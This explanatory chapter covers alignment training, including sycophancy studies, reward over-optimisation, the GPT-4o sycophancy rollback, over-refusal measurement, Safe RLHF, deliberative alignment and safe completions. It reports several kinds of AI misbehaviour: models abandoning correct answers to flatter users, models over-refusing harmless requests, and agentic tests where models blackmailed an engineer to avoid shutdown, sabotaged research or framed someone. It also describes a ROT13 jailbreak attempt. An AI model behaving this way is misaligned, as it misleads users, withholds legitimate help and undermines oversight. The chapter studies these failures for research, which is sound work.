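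For Olmo 3 Instruct, the team had more models to choose from and began with a judge. The SFT checkpoint averaged 51.9, and the older Olmo 2 preference data raised this to 55.5. Updating the judge and the models that wrote the responses did not improve on that score (55.4). The team thinks the new models were all so good that the two responses in a pair hardly differed. Including responses from weak models in every set raised the score to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response raised it to 57.4. Delta learning alone scored 57.6, and combining its pairs with judged pairs raised the score to 60.4.

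Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark rose until the dataset reached about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs. Beyond that, more data did not help or lowered them, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced one form of it through the training of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model tested answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model acknowledge its mistake. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of these exchanges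 in which the model gave up its correct answer.

| Checkpoint | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% |
| After SFT and DPO | 31.6% |
| After SFT, DPO and RLVR | 33.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on reversed delta-learning pairs | 0.6% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

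The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Delta-learning pairs had a much larger effect than judged pairs. Imitating the chosen responses accounted for less than half of the increase, so most of it came from the contrast with the rejected ones. Six other training objectives that also contrast good and bad responses gave rates of 32% or more.

The proposed cause is a difference between the two teachers. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gave up 13.6% of its correct answers under pressure, while Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, gave up only 0.6%. When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the first model to its probability under the second. DPO therefore rewards whatever the first model does more often than the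 second, including behaviour unrelated to quality.

Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The log of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76), and the ratio mattered more than the chosen teacher's own rate. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 44.9% of its answers and Llama 3.2 3B abandoned 26.3%, but the student trained on this pair abandoned only 13.8%. The student of the two Qwen3 models, by contrast, was nearly three times as sycophantic as its chosen teacher, so it went beyond its examples, much like the model that learned to write 81 headings.

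The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% contained more than one user turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs, none of which had a sycophantic answer. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had linked to the behaviour barely changed the result. This suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the data and that developers would not find it by reading examples.

A second model family gave similar results. The sycophancy rate of the official Tülu 3 checkpoints fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO, which used judged pairs from a varied pool of models. When the researchers replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen3 models, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend using teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, which can mean using a judge and a large pool of models. Reversing the pairs cut Olmo's accuracy on the full question set from 56% to 39%, partly because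 long-winded answers ran out of space, so it is not a remedy.

The doubling occurred only when the user's objection was vague. In a further test with six objections that named a particular wrong option, the SFT checkpoint already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the rate after DPO was 96.7%. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covered only short factual questions.

### Sycophancy from biased judgements

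People's own preferences can have a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Suppose that a share p of the model's responses agree with the user before training. With light training, the share changes by about

(1/β) · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Agreement therefore rises whenever the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average than others. The reward model learns to do this from labellers who prefer agreement, perhaps because it sounds supportive or because they share the mistaken belief. If the language model almost never agrees with false beliefs before this training, p is close to zero and there is little agreement to amplify. Under heavier training, average scores no longer reliably predict whether agreement will rise, because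 a few agreeing responses with very high scores can dominate.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then sampled several responses to each prompt from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more responses made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The 64 responses of each kind were generated with explicit instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what a model would write without those instructions.

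This explanation does not seem to fit Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues used a model to check Olmo 3's preference data and found that the chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Sycophancy can apparently come from biased judgements or from differences between teachers, and a check for one cause will miss the other.

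Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible. The method requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and they do not test how well it preserves the model's other abilities.

### Length bias and over-optimisation

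Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and larger models tend to write them, so training on either judged or delta-learning pairs rewards length as well as quality. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks, where longer working helps, but the team almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal tests. The model also performed better after reinforcement learning, possibly because concise answers made better use of a limited response length.

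Length bias is one way a learned reward can differ from what people want. Training a model too hard on such a proxy leads to over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes as a regime where true reward falls as proxy reward rises.

The classic measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true reward with people would have been expensive, so the researchers let one "gold" reward model stand in for them. It labelled the preference pairs, a second reward model learned from those labels, and the policy trained against the second model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve follows

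gold score = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL

with a and b depending on the size of the reward model and its training data. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and training beyond that point makes the responses worse.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point, but did not measurably change the gold score at that distance. In that setup, the penalty was useful only for limiting how far the policy moved, which developers can also do by stopping training early.

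DPO can also be over-optimised, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality and found that the same formula fitted DPO and related methods. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the reference model, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models exaggerated length more. The fall in some Olmo 3 scores beyond 100,000 pairs is consistent with this pattern, although the Olmo team did not measure that distance.

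### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

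OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

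OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The new version did well on the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

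The user trial was poorly suited to detecting this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If users rate agreeable answers highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that uses such ratings. An independent test, such as checking whether the model keeps a correct answer when a user objects, would not have shared that bias.

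OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from training with each change removed, so how much user ratings were to blame is unknown. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

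## Training refusals from examples and safety rewards

Developers teach refusals with the same methods they use for format and helpfulness. The hard part is deciding which prompts the model should refuse, because some look almost identical to prompts it should answer. The training data and the tests therefore have to cover both kinds.

### From harm categories to tests

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes the whole safety-training procedure, though the model is long out of date. Developers begin by deciding what counts as harm. Meta used three broad categories: criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities such as defamation and self-harm, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used 14 narrower categories, from hate speech to animal abuse, and counted a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them.

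Meta's annotators then wrote prompts they expected to draw an unsafe response. They varied the category of harm and the way they asked, because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply with a disguised one.

The annotators also wrote the target responses. Under their guidelines, a response should first address any immediate danger, then explain the risks and, if possible, add further information. Such a response already gives more than a bare refusal, and newer methods aim for "safe completions", which give as much help as is safe.

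Meta needed only a few thousand of these demonstrations for SFT. The model's safe responses were soon more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta switched to preference pairs, for which annotators picked the safest of several responses to a prompt.

Testing has to measure two kinds of error. The unsafe rate is the share of responses to harmful test prompts that a specified judge marks as harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that the model declines.

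Meta's experiment shows how easily a developer can miss over-refusal. Meta held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and increased the safety data in steps from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores improved and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but over-refusal rose. The rate was only about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts, even with all the safety data. It was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

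### Why the training needs harmless look-alikes

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test built from matched prompts. For example, one prompt is about killing a Python process, and its counterpart, in nearly the same words, is about killing a person. A good model answers the first and refuses the second.

Suppose the training data contain only the prompt about killing a person, paired with a refusal. A model that refuses whenever it sees the word "kill" fits these data perfectly, so training won't push it to learn a finer distinction. If the data also include the Python prompt with a normal answer, a model that still puts 99% of its probability on refusing that prompt gives the correct answer a probability of at most 1%, which means a loss of at least 4.6. To fit both examples, the model has to respond differently to the two prompts.

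XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense (asking where to buy a can of coke). Others have a safe target (gutting a fish) or setting (building a weapon in Minecraft), or use a figure of speech (making one's wife explode with laughter). The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible.

The researchers read every response and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects but also helps. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, these figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Mistral 7B Instruct fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones. These models are now outdated, but their results show why XSTest needs both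 safe and unsafe prompts, since a model that answers everything would score perfectly on the safe prompts alone.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts too strongly to particular words. Llama 2 often identified a question as being about a video game but refused anyway, because training had given too much weight to an alarming word in it.

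### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta's annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, and Meta trained a reward model for each. On pairs from Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model's rankings matched the annotators' 63.2% of the time and the safety model's 56.2%. The gap was smaller on safety pairs, at 64.5% for the safety model and 62.8% for the helpfulness model.

Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each response, so Meta used a rule to choose between the two:

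score = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

score = helpfulness score, otherwise

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The table applies the rule to invented scores for the earlier prompt about stealing from a grocery store and the prompt about a Python process.

| Prompt | Response | Tagged as risky? | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score that counts |
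|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a store | practical tips | yes | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Stealing from a store | refusal with a reason | yes | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Killing a Python process | the right command | no | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Killing a Python process | refusal | no | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The refusal correctly scores higher on the first prompt, and the answer correctly scores higher on the second. But once a prompt is tagged as risky, only the safety scores count. If someone tagged the Python prompt as risky because it contains the word "kill", the refusal would score 0.98 and the answer 0.70. Training would then teach the model to over-refuse, even though both reward models had scored the responses sensibly.

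The threshold of 0.15 is meant to catch unsafe responses to prompts without the tag. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. Before training, Meta stretched the scores with the function log [s / (1 − s)], which turns 0.95 into 2.94 and 0.05 into −2.94. It then standardised them and subtracted the usual KL penalty.

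Meta also used the safety reward model to select data for context distillation. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a harmful prompt, collected the language model's response, and then fine-tuned the model to give that response without the instruction. This improved bad responses but made some good ones vague, so Meta kept a new response only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

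### Constitutional AI

An earlier Anthropic assistant often gave evasive answers to sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rated such answers highly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harm with a model's judgements under about ten written principles, called a constitution.

The method begins with a helpful-only model, which has been trained for helpfulness but not for safety. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful about its response, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the revision advises against the hacking for those reasons. The model can repeat this cycle several times, with a principle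 drawn at random each time. The researchers then use the final revisions as demonstrations for SFT on a pretrained model.

The fine-tuned model next writes two responses to each of many harmful prompts. A model then answers a multiple-choice question about which response better satisfies a principle. The researchers combine its answers with human labels for helpfulness, train a single reward model on the mixture, and use that reward model for reinforcement learning. People still choose the principles and write a few worked examples, but they do not label individual responses as harmful.

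Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harm labels. However, the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so the comparison partly measured the quality the new method was meant to improve.

A short list of principles is easier to inspect and change than tens of thousands of private labels. If developers revise a principle, a model can produce new labels without more human labelling. But the method depends on a model that can recognise harm. Bai and colleagues warn that automating these decisions may make them harder to see, and they chose their own principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

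Model judges now also score responses directly during reinforcement learning. *JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained this way. A stronger model checks its responses against a safety rubric, and violations reduce the reward. The reward also covers factual accuracy, format and helpfulness, so safety shares a training stage with these other goals. The finished model scored 99% or more on several safety benchmarks, but none of the six benchmark categories was over-refusal, so these scores do not show how often it refuses harmless requests.

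### Safe RLHF and the Lagrange multiplier

Another way to combine helpfulness and harm is to subtract a fixed multiple of the harm score from the reward. The right multiple is hard to guess, and it may change as the model becomes safer. Dai and colleagues instead set a limit on harm and let the training algorithm adjust the multiple.

Their annotators ranked responses for helpfulness and harmlessness separately and also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harm rankings and labels train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. For a response y_h that is more harmful than y_s, its loss is

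loss = −log σ( C(y_h) − C(y_s) ) − log σ( s_h · C(y_h) ) − log σ( s_s · C(y_s) )

where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual reward-model loss, which only ranks the responses. The other two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the limit a meaning.

The training problem is then

maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to: average of C(x, y) ≤ b

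where b is the limit. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which turns the limit into an adjustable penalty:

L = average R − λ · (average C − b), with λ ≥ 0

PPO updates the policy to increase L, with a KL penalty as before. After each update, the algorithm also adjusts the multiplier:

log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · (average C − b)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. If it is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. In the third round of training, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04. With those settings, an average cost 2 points above the limit would raise λ to 1.08 in one step, and an average 2 points below would lower it to 0.92.

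Suppose that tips for a thief have a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. Each response's score is its reward minus λ times its cost. With λ at 0.2, the tips score 2.6 and the refusal 1.4, so training favours the tips. With λ at 1, the tips score 1 and the refusal 3. Training favours the refusal whenever λ is above 0.5.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, and in the later rounds added new harmful prompts that they found by attacking their own model. Their crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts unsafe, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. The team then tried seven fixed weights in place of the adjustable multiplier. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense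 of the other, and moderate weights also did worse than the multiplier.

Labelling helpfulness and safety separately also seems to have helped. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on only 61.7% of overall preferences. Training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less.

The constraint's weak point is that it limits the average cost, which lets many very safe responses offset a dangerous one. With the limit of −3 used in the later rounds, 99 responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 20 would pass, because their average is −3.76. The researchers first wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but found this impractical for reinforcement learning.

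*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even this limit, and instead requires the constraint to hold with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. Another successor, SafeDPO, solves the constrained problem by supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining by applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

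### SFT and preference training for refusals

The published results for Llama 2, Constitutional AI and Safe RLHF come from different models and tests, so they do not show which signal works best. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three simpler methods on the same base models: plain SFT, SFT on responses that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. ORPO is a preference method that adds to the SFT loss a term favouring the chosen response. Unlike DPO, it needs no reference model.

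The table gives their results in per cent. The tests used 420 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, some direct and some disguised, and 2,000 disguised ones from WildJailbreak. The model Llama Guard 3 classified the responses to both sets as safe or unsafe.

| Base model | Training | Unsafe rate, StrongREJECT | Unsafe rate, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 65.5 | 55.5 | 6.0 |
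| | SFT | 34.3 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 6.7 | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 1.2 | 21.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 72.1 | 59.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 31.0 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 7.9 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 0.0 | 3.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 33.3 | 51.2 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 7.4 | 35.3 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 4.3 | 36.6 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 3.8 | 18.8 | 32.0 |

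ORPO had the lowest unsafe rate on both tests for all three models, although for Qwen on StrongREJECT its lead over SFT with reasoning was too small to be meaningful. Plain SFT made the models refuse more requests of all kinds and had the highest over-refusal rate on every model, but it did not make them especially safe.

ORPO produced the least over-refusal on Llama, while SFT with reasoning produced the least on Gemma and Qwen. Only the Gemma result is clear-cut, at 0.8% for SFT with reasoning against 31.6% for ORPO, because the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap on the other models. Reasoning did little to help the models refuse the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, and it made no significant difference on Qwen. In one example, the Llama model reasoned that a disguised request for misinformation was safe, then complied.

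The methods were trained on different data, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs preference pairs, so it used 11,179 BeaverTails prompts and no ordinary instructions. Its lower unsafe rates may therefore be partly due to the larger amount of safety data.

The plain SFT models refused 36% to 62% of the safe XSTest prompts, even though their training data included four ordinary instructions for every safety prompt. Ordinary harmless examples seem to be a poor substitute for harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

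Nguyen and colleagues measured over-refusal by searching responses for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which can miss refusals worded differently. The measurements also vary between runs. When they ran the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint twice on 256 harmless prompts, 18 responses changed from refusal to compliance.

The Gemma model's general ability also suffered. On 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored about 54% after plain SFT, 46% after ORPO and 42% after SFT with reasoning. Gemma's very low over-refusal rate therefore came with a lower knowledge score and extra computation to write out the reasoning.

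### Cleaning and ordering the preference pairs

Preference training for safety can fail when developers assume that chosen responses are safe and rejected ones are unsafe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses in two widely used datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer of two responses. In the single-turn part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because annotators had often rejected them for being unhelpful. One was a polite refusal to give out a senator's home address, and DPO on that pair would make the refusal less likely.

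The researchers kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840. They then tested whether the order of the pairs matters. To estimate the difficulty of each pair, they had the untrained model respond to the prompt and calculated

margin = similarity(model's response, safe response) − similarity(model's response, unsafe response)

A separate program calculates the similarity score by comparing the meanings of two texts. A high margin means the model already responds much as it should, so the pair is easy.

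Training runs through three groups of pairs, from easy to hard. Within each group, the algorithm draws from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows quickly at first. The pool contains half of the group's pairs after a quarter of the steps and about 71% after half of the steps. At the end of each group, the current policy becomes the new reference model for DPO.

The experiments used versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that others had modified to remove the refusal behaviour. On three sets of harmful prompts unlike the training data, the average unsafe rate was 23.5% with ordinary DPO and 9.9% with the ordered version. Across five kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Qwen's unsafe rate fell most, by 24.8 points, compared with about 8 points for each of the other models. The growing pool accounts for much of the gain, since using it without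 the three groups lowered the average unsafe rate by 9.7 points.

Ordering helped most with harms that were rare in training. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. In those categories, the unsafe rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, compared with 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones. The judge was again GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 sampled responses. Nearly all its errors were harmful responses it had marked as safe, so the true unsafe rates are probably somewhat higher.

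The models scored 0.9 to 3.0 points lower on MMLU than they did with ordinary DPO, and LLaMA scored 3.2 points lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The benefit was much smaller for the original releases of the three models, which already refused nearly all the harmful test prompts.

Over-refusal on XSTest stayed between 0% and 1.6% with either version of DPO, compared with the 32% to 34% that Nguyen and colleagues measured after ORPO. The starting point may explain much of this difference. Kumar and colleagues began with chat models that had already learned to answer ordinary questions and trained only a small set of added weights. Nguyen and colleagues trained all the weights of base models, and their ORPO data contained no ordinary instructions. Over-refusal rates therefore depend on earlier training and the data mixture as well as the method used to teach refusals.

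## Training on a written safety specification and its reasons

Developers who teach refusals from examples usually start from written rules. People or other models apply these rules to produce the demonstrations, preference pairs and scores that the model trains on. The model never trains on the rules themselves, even in Constitutional AI, where the principles guide the labelling and the model has to infer them from the results. Newer methods put the text of the rules into the training data, and some add the reasons for them.

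### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1 and its other early reasoning models. The method needs a helpful-only reasoning model and a set of prompts grouped by type of harm. Each type has its own safety specification, a written statement of what the model may and may not output. The training has four steps.

1. The developers put the relevant specification in the system prompt and have the model respond to a harmful or borderline prompt. With the rules in view, the model cites and applies them in its reasoning trace.
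2. A judge, which is another model with access to the specification, scores the responses, and the developers discard the bad ones.
3. The developers delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what is left.
4. Reinforcement learning follows. The model now responds without the specification, while the judge can still read it and supplies the reward.

In the first step, a prompt x and a specification S lead the model to write a trace z and an answer y. The SFT loss in the third step is

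loss = −log p(z, y | x)

The fine-tuning prompt omits the specification S, so the model learns to produce the same reasoning and answers without being shown S. Meta did something similar for Llama 2 when it deleted a short safety instruction from the prompt before fine-tuning. The new element here is the reasoning trace, which contains the rules and the steps for applying them. The model therefore learns to recall both, whereas Llama 2 learned only the final answers.

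A labelled refusal shows that a model should refuse one request, but not why, so the model may learn to react to an alarming word instead. A reasoning trace that cites a rule about hurting people gives the reason. OpenAI argues that inferring rules from labels uses data inefficiently and puts the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse in the wrong places, and that earlier models could not reason through borderline cases before answering.

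One published trace shows o1 handling a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. The user wrote the request in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and told the model not to print the decoded text. The request was for a way to pay for a pornographic website without being traced by the police. o1 decoded the message, recalled the rule against helping people break the law, identified the code as a trick, and then refused.

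OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks while still answering the harmless prompts in XSTest. Those models differ from o1 in much more than safety training, so the comparison does not show how much deliberative alignment contributed. A clear practical advantage of the method is that people don't have to write or label the responses.

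A specification settles only the cases it covers clearly. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 queries that force a choice between two principles in developers' specifications. They found thousands of cases in which the text contradicted itself or had more than one reasonable reading. In such cases, a model that recalls the text perfectly still has to decide what to do. Earlier training also affects safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model.

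### Safe completions

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI changed what the reinforcement learning step rewards. Refusal training had rewarded the model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing, and the correct choice depended on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can fail. They asked o3, a reasoning model with refusal training, for the electrical details needed to remotely ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when a blunter request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

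Such a request is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful applications. The user's intent is unclear, but a judge can still assess how much an answer would help someone cause harm, so safe-completion training bases the model's reward on its answer.

The SFT stage works as in deliberative alignment, except that the model learns to choose among three kinds of response. It can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a brief reason and some alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each response is

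r = h · s

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with the specification, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score h is high if the response does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example with safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

The table applies the formula to four possible responses to the firework request. The scores are invented.

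| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation with every figure | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Partial answer with rough figures | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| No figures, but safety standards and other legitimate help | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The last response scores highest and resembles GPT-5's answer. GPT-5 declined to give currents or resistances, referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a circuit template without numbers. Refusal training would have rewarded the full calculation if the prompt was judged harmless and the bare refusal if it was judged harmful. On a prompt tagged as risky, Llama 2's rule would have scored the last two responses equally because it would have counted only the safety score.

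However, the product does not strictly limit harm. In this example, the full calculation would earn the highest reward if the judge gave it a safety score above 0.67. Training with a judge that is too lenient on borderline answers would therefore teach the model to give them.

OpenAI also rewrote its specification on wrongdoing. Whether the model should answer now depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, instead of whether the user is asking for advice or instructions. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of well-known methods when asked how car thieves operate. It should still refuse if the user states an intent to do harm, such as blowing up a building, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

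Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. Another model judged whether each response was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the kind of safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones.

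In a comparison of two released models, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 points on malicious ones. Some of that gain may come from the models' differences in architecture, training data and general ability.

In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The larger rise is partly due to the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety advice scores 2. Human reviewers provided a more independent check by judging responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's specification.

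| | Refusal training, controlled | Safe completions, controlled | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its rival | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining unsafe responses also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, a model judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safe completions improved helpfulness by about half a point and left safety unchanged.

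Refusal training did slightly better on requests for help with wrongdoing, presumably because a model that tries to give some help will sometimes give too much. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

### Teaching Claude why

Safety training can also fail because it covers the wrong kind of situation. In 2025, Anthropic tested models in fictional ethical dilemmas where they worked as agents, acting by calling tools. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) searched Claude's training for the cause and looked for a remedy that would also work outside this test.

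They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data. Nearly all of it was ordinary chats without tools, so Claude had learned little about how to behave as an agent. They suspect that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

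The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test. The researchers generated thousands of honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that contained no misbehaviour. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three other honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Average misalignment rate |
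|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, good behaviour with better reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
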